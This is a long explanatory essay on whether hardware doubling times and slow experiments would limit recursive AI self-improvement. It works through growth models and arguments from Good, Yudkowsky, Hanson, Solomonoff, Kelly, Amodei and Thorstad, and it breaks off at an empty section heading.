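# Would hardware doubling times and slow research limit an AI that improves itself?

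## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one still. People have argued since the 1960s about how fast this process would run, and much of the argument is about how long it would have to wait for hardware and experimental results. An AI that designs its successor still needs chips to run on, and chip factories take years to build. It also has to test its ideas, which today mostly means training models and looking at the results. This can take months for a large model. Even if the AI thought a thousand times faster than a person, factories and training runs would not finish a thousand times sooner.

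These waits may set the pace of progress even after machines do all the research. Or the machines may find ways around them, such as algorithms that need fewer chips, experiments that reveal more per run, or better chips at shorter intervals. AI companies now treat this as a practical matter. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a future in which AI systems build their own successors. Favaro and Clark expect the pace there to depend entirely on how much computing power is available, or on how quickly the systems discover efficiencies. Most of the dispute is over which of these two would set the pace. In another of their scenarios, which they think unlikely, limits on chip fabrication or the electricity grid hold back progress.

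### Good's argument and two meanings of "singularity"

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

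The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), supplied the step that makes the argument repeat. If people designed the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself, and so can its successor. Chalmers noted that the argument assumes one can compare intelligence between systems, and that no war, disaster or deliberate decision stops the work.

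Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to arrive. When Chalmers attached times to the steps, he was deliberately cautious and took "soon after" to mean "within decades". Good's premises would hold even if each better machine took twice as long to arrive as the one before, but that would look nothing like an explosion.

Writers often call the explosion "the singularity", a word for which Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Two of them matter here. The first is the mathematical sense, in which growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg remarked that few people, if any, think this plausible as a forecast. The second is a point in history when machines take over research from people. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word, used it in a way closer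 to the second sense. In *The coming technological singularity* (1993), he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

Different versions of the question rely on different senses. People use the mathematical sense when they ask whether hardware doublings would come faster and faster, as in the series of halving intervals that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996, because the intervals add up to a finite time and so give a date. Favaro and Clark use the historical sense, asking what limits the pace once machines do the research. People who expect chips and experiments to keep to calendar time (time as the outside world measures it) also use the historical sense, as do most of the economists who ask whether better software alone could keep progress speeding up.

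An objection can refute one version of the claim but not the other. Chalmers granted that physical limits rule out infinite computing speed. But human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limit, so growth could go a very long way before reaching it.

### Three routes by which AI can improve AI

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three feedback loops, each with its own built-in delay.

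The quickest way for an AI to improve itself is through better algorithms. With a better training method or better training data, the same chips produce a more capable model. The main delay is training, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes about three months for a new leading model. Improving an existing model, such as by fine-tuning it on more examples, takes much less time.

Better chip designs take longer to have much effect. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but a small batch of new chips changes little. The three authors estimated this delay from NVIDIA's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every 12 months. At that rate, it would take roughly a year to make as many new chips as the world already has. A company that reserved a larger share of the new chips for one big training run could have enough of them sooner.

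The slowest route is to make more chips, which requires new factories that take years to build. To automate this fully, AI would need robots that can mine the materials, put up the buildings and run the machinery.

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach the three kinds of work in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, inside companies that can observe their own staff and generate their own training data. Chip design also happens on computers, but people learn much of the skill through apprenticeships at other firms, and the tests are physical. The delays given are current ones, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that AI might shorten them.

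Hardware doubling times directly affect the two chip routes. They affect the algorithm route only if the search for better algorithms needs more and more hardware, and the opposing sides disagree about whether it does.

### Compute, and what it buys

Compute is the amount of computation that goes into a task. AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute produces a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Experimental compute tests research ideas, as when a team trains a small model to see whether a new method helps, then throws the model away. Inference compute runs finished models, such as a chatbot answering a customer or an AI system doing research by writing code for the next experiment.

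Experiments and other exploratory work take a large share of AI companies' spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 percent and 12 percent. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation would differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024.

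Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that one algorithm is twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, the compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text had fallen by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years.

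Hardware doubling times depend on what is being measured, such as performance per dollar, the world's total installed capacity, or the compute used to train a single model. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, total AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and the training compute of notable models every five or six months.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company with four times another's training compute and three times its algorithmic efficiency has twelve times its effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the example of algorithms that need half as much compute each year, which doubles effective compute every 12 months even without new chips. The multiplication is valid only if an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and Cunningham and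 colleagues think this is wrong for much of the progress so far.

The last term, elasticity, comes from economics. It is the percentage change in an output when one input increases by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If 1 percent more experimental compute brings 0.4 percent more discoveries a year, the elasticity is 0.4. If it stays at 0.4 as compute grows, doubling the compute raises yearly discoveries by about 32 percent.

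### The simplest growth model

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. The simplest model makes the rate of improvement depend on the present level of A:

rate of improvement = k × A^E

k covers everything from outside the loop, such as human researchers and chips, and is constant in the model. E is the total elasticity, meaning that when A is 1 percent higher, improvements arrive about E percent faster. A grows by the same percentage each year only if the rate of improvement rises in proportion to A, so the dividing line is E = 1.

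Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the three cases run like this:

| E | Successive doublings, in months | A after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | about 26 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | none: A reaches infinity after about 41 months |

With E at 0.5, A never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With E at 1, growth is exponential and steady. With E at 1.5, growth accelerates, and because the model holds E constant forever, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the mathematical singularity. Economists have tended to choose equations that exclude it because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thought this was a poor reason, since an equation can fit growth well for a while and then cease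 to apply. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish a growth rate that rises without bound while output stays finite at every date from one that rises so fast that output becomes infinite at a particular date.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues calculate E from two feedback loops. In one, existing discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add the two results to get E.

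As an invented example, suppose the direct effect of past discoveries is 0.3. Suppose also that 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.8 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capable AI yields 0.5 percent more improvements. The second loop then contributes 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and E is 0.7. If AI takes on enough more of the research to raise the last figure from 0.5 to 1, the loop contributes 0.8, E becomes 1.1, and growth that was slowing down begins to accelerate.

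Good's premises establish that the second loop exists, but his "unquestionably" holds only if the total exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not exceed 1 if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds the loop back. Other studies state the same kind of threshold in terms of the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort so far.

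### Speed-ups that fade and accelerations that end

If AI systems replaced human researchers overnight and everything went ten times faster, the change would be a one-time speed-up. In the model, k rises tenfold and E stays the same. If E is 0.5, the next doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12, and the ones after that take 1.7, 2.4 and 3.4 months. After about 26 months, A has grown a hundredfold and a doubling takes 12 months again.

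If E is exactly 1, the tenfold pace lasts but never rises further. Trammell and Korinek give the Industrial Revolution as a similar example, since it lifted world economic growth from near zero to a little over 2 percent a year. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that progress keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed, which happens only if E is above 1. The condition about fixed inputs matters when reading real data because AI companies have been adding staff and chips every year, and these additions may explain much of any faster pace.

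A speed-up that fades can still be enormous. Without it, the hundredfold gain in the example would have taken almost 22 years. Davidson and colleagues therefore use "intelligence explosion" for any feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast, whether or not the pace keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same progress could therefore differ on whether to call it an intelligence explosion.

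Accelerations also end, as human population growth did in the example Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). More people had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. The doubling from 200 million took about 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. In the 1970s, population growth fell below this accelerating trend. The three authors expect any technology's acceleration to end too, because returns shrink as the technology nears some physical limit.

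An AI's self-improvement could end early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to a tenth reduces the total to 55 percent of what it was, and cutting it to a hundredth reduces the total to 50.5 percent. Overall efficiency cannot double until someone improves the other process too.

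## The view that doubling times shrink once the researchers are computers

The simplest argument for ever-faster progress is about hardware. When he was seventeen, Eliezer Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen to Moore's law when computers were doing the research. Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on the dangers of advanced AI, recalls this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Moore's law originally described the number of transistors that fit on a chip, but he uses the name loosely for any steady exponential improvement in computing. In this argument, the quantity that doubles is speed.

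Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* opens with his answer, which Papworth (2005) reproduces in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. He starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. He restates the period as two years of work, then as two "subjective" years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them (also called "researcher time").

For human researchers the three versions are equivalent. For AI researchers who run on the computers they are improving, they are not. Suppose AIs reach human ability and work at human speed. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, and they move onto the new machines. Their next two years of work then take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

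2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the computers are about a thousand times faster, and less than two days of the four years remain. Yudkowsky combined the series with the computing speeds of the day and an estimate of the brain's processing power to get a date of 2021.

Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could get faster without becoming better designers, or the reverse. If each generation were twice as fast and also 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within the four years. Chalmers also notes that Yudkowsky's essay is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its date or its argument from hardware trends.

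### An earlier version with more researchers

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered an increase in the number of researchers rather than their speed. The measure that doubled in his article was computing power per dollar.

Solomonoff assumed that this measure doubled every four years and that its growth rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

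He worked through a case in which machines equivalent to the whole human computer science community cost $100 million, and someone spends $10 million a year on them. The number of artificial scientists becomes infinite after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this to a little over four and a half years, so the time falls much less than proportionally.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually show the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Computing had become cheaper only because new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold over those 11 years.

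His model treats doubling the number of researchers as equivalent to doubling their speed. Yudkowsky thinks speed helps more, because many discoveries can only be made after earlier ones. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor while other people were still discovering electricity.

### The equation for researchers who speed up

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson held a long online debate about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson is an economist who has modelled economies run by software copies of human brains, usually called uploads or emulations. In one post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky used uploads to express the 1996 series as an equation.

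He imagined the researchers, the engineers and everyone else in the economy running on the chips that the economy itself produces. Robots supply hands and eyes that keep pace. The symbols are:

- t, calendar time
- y, the total researcher time that has passed
- s, the speed of computers, with the starting speed as 1
- R, the research curve, which gives the computer speed reached after a given amount of research

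When people do the research, they think at a constant speed, so researcher time and calendar time are the same. Moore's law is then s = R(t) = e^t, where s is computer speed and t is time. The unit of time is how long speed takes to rise by a factor of e (about 2.718), which is about 26 months if speed doubles every 18 months.

Yudkowsky then assumed that the curve really depends on research done, not on the date, so that s = R(y) = e^y. When the researchers run on the chips, a chip twice as fast gives them two years of research in each calendar year. Researcher time therefore passes at the rate s:

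dy/dt = s = e^y

To solve this, move everything with y to one side, which gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Taking logarithms gives

y = −ln(C − t)

The speed of the computers is e^y, or 1/(C − t). It doubles each time C − t halves, and becomes infinite when t reaches C. If the researchers begin at human speed, C is one unit, or about 26 months. The step-by-step series with 18-month doublings adds up to 36 months because its researchers wait for a complete doubling before they move to faster chips, while in the equation they benefit from every small improvement immediately.

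In the simple growth model, where the rate of improvement is proportional to A^E, E is 2 here. One factor of s comes from Moore's law, since faster chips improve by a larger absolute amount in each researcher year. The other comes from fitting more researcher years into each calendar year. If chips instead gained the same amount of speed in every researcher year, only the second factor would remain, so E would be 1 and the calendar doubling time would stay constant.

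Much depends on whether chips would keep doubling at regular intervals of researcher time. Yudkowsky pointed out that history cannot settle this directly, because human researchers have always thought at the same speed. The record fits a law measured in researcher time exactly as well as one measured in orbits of Mars. He preferred the law based on researcher time because chips improve through researchers' work.

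That is a reasonable preference, but the number of people has changed too. One commenter on the post asked how much of Moore's law came from the semiconductor industry drawing in more researchers over fifty years. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that Intel, then the leading chip maker, had invested exponentially more researcher-hours in successive generations. If the growing workforce explains part of the trend, a team of fixed size that only thought faster would not keep doubling chip speed every 18 months of its own time. The 2008 scenario partly avoids this problem by running the whole economy on the chips, including the investors and customers who pay for a growing industry. AI researchers in an otherwise human economy would not have that advantage.

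### Using computers and running on them

Chip engineers already use computers, but Yudkowsky argued that this alone does not make Moore's law a strong feedback loop. He compared it to saving. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond paying $500 a year has used earnings to raise earnings, but only once. A $10,000 windfall would not change that person's future income unless they habitually reinvested. One can test for a strong feedback loop by adding to the accumulated stock and seeing whether the growth rate changes.

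Yudkowsky applied the test to Intel. He imagined its engineers working with computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but not learn how the machines worked. He expected little change in either case. Chips might double every 19 months with the older computers, or every 17 with the newer ones, instead of every 18. He guessed that Intel spent much less on computing than on salaries and factories, and that computing power was not what limited its engineers.

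The same test has a very different result when the engineers run on the chips. If they receive chips from six doublings in the future, but no new knowledge, their whole civilisation runs 64 times faster, and they make progress 64 times faster in calendar time. The only change they might notice is that the planets seem to move more slowly across the sky.

Yudkowsky said he did not work at Intel and was open to correction, and two commenters tried to correct him. One, called GenericThinker, argued that engineers have to simulate a new chip design to find its errors before they manufacture it, and that 1998 hardware could not have simulated the most advanced research chips of 2008. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers together. This would cost more, but he expected the cost to remain an insignificant share of the company's income. He conceded that simulating the physics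 of entirely new chip technologies might be a problem.

The other commenter, Jed, had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, which develops the manufacturing methods. He thought that progress rose nearly in proportion to computing power, and that many slow processors could not generally replace a fast one because the software was too hard to write. He estimated that Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, which needs a lot of physical experimentation. Jed conservatively assumed that faster computers would not speed up those experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations.

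Jed's account weakens Yudkowsky's claim about Intel and also creates a difficulty for the equation. Human engineers' computers kept getting faster while the engineers themselves did not. According to Jed, design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because faster computers handled the extra work. Engineers who run on the chips lose this benefit. When chip speed doubles, their thinking and their simulations both double in speed, so by their own clocks, simulating a given chip takes as long as before and simulating a more complex one takes longer.

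In the extreme case, simulation alone sets the pace and each generation of chips needs twice as much of it. Unless the engineers buy more computers, the doubled work cancels the doubled speed, and every generation takes 18 calendar months, just as it did with human engineers. The truth was presumably somewhere between this case and Yudkowsky's equation, but a few comments from one former employee are not enough to determine where.

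### Stalls and slow instruments

The equation does not require Moore's law to continue smoothly. Yudkowsky considered a world in which human engineers would make no progress from 2020 to 2030, until a hard-won breakthrough restarted the trend. In the uploaded civilisation, the same gap lasts ten years of researcher time. Computer speed stays flat during the gap, and the researchers keep running at the speed the chips had already reached.

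A stall in research can last far longer in calendar time if it comes early, when the researchers are running more slowly. A stall that takes ten years of the researchers' time lasts five calendar years if they run at twice human speed, but about 57 days if they run at 64 times human speed. If progress stops permanently, the researchers keep their speed but never get any faster.

Yudkowsky offered a general method that works from any forecast of how chips would improve with human researchers. It treats the forecast's dates as researcher time, y, and solves dy/dt = R(y) to find the calendar dates, t, where R(y) is the forecast chip speed.

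The recipe also covers the case where research is limited by the speed of sensors and manipulators rather than the speed of thought. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster gains little if the robot arm that sets up the experiment moves at its old speed. In that case, y counts time at the speed of the sensors and manipulators, and a different curve, R_sm, describes how quickly research improves them. As an invented example, suppose they double in speed every six years of their own working time. The doublings then take 6 years, 3 years, 18 months and so on, adding up to 12 years. Progress still accelerates, but it starts much more slowly.

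In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that thinking was the usual limit in science. Most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep, which would make no sense if the instruments were the scarce resource. Particle accelerators and large telescopes are exceptions, where people schedule every minute. The overnight closures are decent evidence that thinking is the limit for researchers who work at human speed, but much weaker evidence for researchers who think a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky noted that sensors and manipulators had been improving more slowly than computers, and that if these trends continued, fast researchers would soon be waiting for slow robotic hands. He expected investment to shift toward better instruments, but thought that building them would still take longer than rewriting an algorithm.

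Even this version assumes that every tool gets faster as research proceeds. The equation does not include any step that takes the same calendar time however fast everyone works.

### Yudkowsky's disclaimers and Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky said that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". Like Chalmers, he accepted that physics rules out infinite speed, so the curve has to bend before it reaches C. He could not explain how a whole civilisation would move onto computers. If it did, people would also copy good researchers and try to make the uploads more intelligent, which would matter much more than running them faster. He wrote that a chimpanzee given a hundred years cannot do what a human does in 95. He also called Moore's law a red herring for forecasting when AI would arrive. He meant the scenario to show how differently a process grows when its output keeps feeding back into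 its speed.

Hanson replied in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and omitted the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. He did not list those parts there, but such models normally treat labour, equipment and investment separately, so they can show what happens when one grows much faster than the others. Yudkowsky includes only researcher time and computer speed in his equation and assumes that everything else keeps up. Another commenter argued that chip factories are extremely expensive and Intel depends on the rest of the world economy, so running its engineers on its own chips would speed the company up only so far.

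Hanson also objected to the word "recursion", because a feedback loop need not produce accelerating growth, and he thought which kinds of AI would accelerate was an open question. Yudkowsky agreed that most would not. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can make itself faster by optimising its own code, but then the improvement stops. He used "adding a recursion" to mean replacing growth that depends on the date with growth that depends on what has already accumulated, which can speed a process up or slow it down.

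Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less here than their tone suggests. Hanson asked for evidence that a real AI project would have the strong feedback the equation assumes, and Yudkowsky meant only to show what would follow if it did.

### What changed by 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky gave the series again, with doublings of 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, adding up to 36 months, and credited a similar model to the roboticist Hans Moravec. He now called the series a naive extrapolation and defended only the weaker claim that chips would improve much faster than before if their designers could speed up their own thinking.

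Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating Moore's law as a function of calendar time. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart showed a steady trend continuing after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards. Minds a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and he saw no reason why their next generation of chips should still take 18 months.

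He compared this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument in the 1970s that a statistical pattern observed under one government policy can break down when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour. Moore's law, similarly, is a pattern observed with human engineers. Hanson was more suspicious of explanations that relied on quantities nobody had measured, such as the underlying difficulty of improving chips, and preferred to extrapolate from past economic transitions.

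Yudkowsky argued that chips were unlikely to become harder to improve so quickly that faster researchers could not speed up progress. If difficulty had been rising that fast, human engineers working at constant speed should have seen progress fall well below an exponential. They had not, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AIs took over the research.

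By Yudkowsky's own account, Intel's researcher-hours and spending had grown exponentially. The argument would be strong if human effort had been constant, but research could have been getting much harder while a growing workforce made up for it. AI researchers would then need some of their extra speed just to maintain the old pace. Yudkowsky replies that computing power had doubled faster than investment had. That suggests good returns to research, but it doesn't show that faster thought alone would produce the 1996 series.

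The larger change was that Yudkowsky no longer expected hardware doublings to matter much. Intel's new factories had barely increased the speed of a single processor since 2004, and most of the gains came from putting more processors side by side. More importantly, he expected better algorithms to bring larger and faster returns. If an AI can keep reinvesting its gains, an investment that adds a tenth of a percent to its capability every hour multiplies that capability more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that takes the whole year to multiply it a hundredfold. An AI with that choice would rewrite its code or rent more existing computers before it waited for a chip factory.

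Yudkowsky also informally ranked the ways of using additional computing power. More minds would help least, larger or faster minds would help more, and better-designed minds would help most. Hanson, whose model counted only additional minds, replied that leaving out the other effects did not mean he thought them negligible. By this point Yudkowsky's argument had moved close to the one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which AI software keeps improving itself without new hardware.

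## The view that hardware and experiments keep to calendar time

Hanson had doubted since at least 1998 that faster computers would make progress explode. That September, members of the Extropians email list, where people discussed radical future technologies, debated the singularity with Vinge. Vinge had written that computers could run simulations faster than brains can, and that the resulting speed-up might look vertical compared with the human era. Hanson took him to mean that progress gets faster as processors do, and compared that claim with history.

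The claim fits history badly when progress is measured in economists' usual ways, such as by growth in world output. Progress sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though human brains never got faster. Computers got much faster during the twentieth century, but the rate of progress hardly changed.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter. He said their total power would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and problem-solving ability might then increase by a factor of thousands or millions. Hanson accepted total computing power as the right measure. But if it kept growing at its current rate even after computers dominated the economy, the doubling time would be perhaps two years, and he was not sure this was as fast as Vinge had in mind. Finney also suggested that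 laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that this had been true for a long time, and that the rate at which people absorb change had long limited growth.

Even in Hanson's sceptical case, output would double every two years and grow a thousandfold in twenty. An economy that grows a little over 2 percent a year takes more than thirty years to double, about fifteen times as long. Hanson's case is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's series, in which the doubling time itself keeps halving.

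Hanson called that series the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on all the thinking in the world, it should have fallen as the human population tripled after 1930, but it had not fallen in proportion. If it depended only on the thinking of hardware researchers, it should have fallen as their numbers grew. He believed it had not fallen in proportion to those numbers either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

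Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, and that nanotechnology, quantum computing and greater intelligence would disrupt Moore's law anyway. He expected the singularity to come between one hour and one year after someone built an AI with superhuman scientific ability.

Hanson's evidence is about the number of researchers, and weak returns from adding researchers don't prove weak returns from speeding them up, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's series. The objection is stronger for steps whose duration doesn't depend on how many researchers there are or how fast they think.

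### When part of each doubling cannot be hurried

Suppose, for illustration, that computing speed doubles every 18 months, with 12 months spent on thinking and 6 on physical work, such as building equipment and making test chips. AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so their thinking takes half as long after each doubling, but the physical work still takes 6 months. Successive doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching 6.

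The thinking takes no more than 24 months in total, however many doublings there are. The physical work adds six months per doubling, so n doublings take just under 6n + 24 months. Twenty doublings, which make computers about a million times faster, take 12 years instead of 30. Growth levels off at three times its initial rate. Computing speed then quadruples every year but never becomes infinite.

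The same reasoning applies to any process with a step that nobody can hurry. If that step takes a fraction f of the original time, infinitely fast thinking can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/f. Here f is one third, so the limit is a factor of three.

The result changes completely if the physical work gets faster too:

| Physical work in successive doublings, in months | Successive doublings, in months | Time for 20 doublings | When speed becomes infinite |
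|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 18, 12, 9, 7.5, 6.8 | 144 months | never |
| 6, 5.4, 4.9, 4.4, 3.9 (10 percent less each time) | 18, 11.4, 7.9, 5.9, 4.7 | 77 months | after 84 months |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 (6 divided by the number of the doubling) | 18, 9, 5, 3, 2 | 46 months | never |
| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 (half as much each time) | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3, 1.1 | 36 months | after 36 months |

If each doubling shortens the physical work by only 10 percent, the mathematical singularity returns, because the waits then have a finite sum. In the third row the waits also shrink toward zero, but 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 and so on has no finite sum, so speed never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that, in general, growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the time around the feedback loop approaches zero rapidly. It also identifies a neglected class of growth, like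 that in the third row, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

The third row reaches a millionfold gain well before the second, even though only the second approaches infinity. A sceptic who rules out infinity has therefore learned little about how fast progress would be over any range that matters. The sceptic also needs to know the shortest time the physical work could ever take. If that is six months, progress looks like the first row, but if it is a week, doublings could eventually come almost once a week.

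### Experiments on things that move at their own pace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thought that believers in a singularity had forgotten about this kind of waiting. His essay "Thinkism" (2008) takes its title from his word for the mistaken belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. For example, he criticised the hope that a superhuman AI would soon cure ageing, arguing that nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading all the existing literature and thinking hard. Much of the necessary data does not exist yet, and getting it takes experiments on living things, which age and metabolise at their own pace. Physics has the same problem, because studying subatomic particles takes enormous machines that people have to build.

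Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of this in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Some fields lack raw data. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and customs slow people down, and physical laws set absolute limits. A project such as curing a cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time, regardless of how much intelligence is available.

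The two differ on how long that minimum is. Kelly treats thinking as a small part of science and expects no sudden jump. Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. He thinks the obstacles hold intelligence back at first, but that it gradually gets around them, for example by designing better experiments.

By the arithmetic above, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps that nobody can speed up take no more than a tenth of the present schedule. Amodei gives examples to suggest that this condition could be met. Biologists had known of the bacterial immune system CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes, and most of that delay was in the thinking. Clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so detecting their effect takes many patients. A much better drug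 could get through sooner.

These are good examples of avoidable delay, but they are too few to show what share of biology's delays is avoidable, and Amodei runs a company that sells the technology. AI research also differs from biology. Researchers can't shorten ten years of a patient's life, but AI experiments run on chips, so researchers can make them smaller or run many at once.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

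The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic sceptical argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt the predicted growth.

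He first argues that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that we should assign it a low probability unless strong evidence supports it. As a warning, he cites the accelerating curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. But population growth had accelerated for centuries before it slowed, so how extraordinary the hypothesis looks depends partly on which history we compare it with.

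The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad attributes the difficulty to the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it. But harder discoveries slow progress only if research effort grows more slowly than the difficulty does. Thorstad notes that his claim is about how much a fixed amount of research yields, and leaves open how much research AI systems would supply.

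Algorithms also face the bottleneck in the fixed-step example if some of their parts cannot be sped up. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power plants, and it is not plausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Thorstad writes at one point that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he writes that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. In the fixed-step example, the bottleneck stops the acceleration, but computers still become four times faster every year.

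The fourth reason is physical limits. The best transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits must stop growth eventually, but we cannot tell from the width of a transistor how far software could improve first.

The last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration rose only linearly as computing power rose exponentially. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

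This argument depends heavily on the scale used to measure ability. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the expected ratio of scores against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. The relevant measure for a feedback loop is how much research a system gets done, which chess ratings don't measure.

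### Bostrom's model and the replies to the critics

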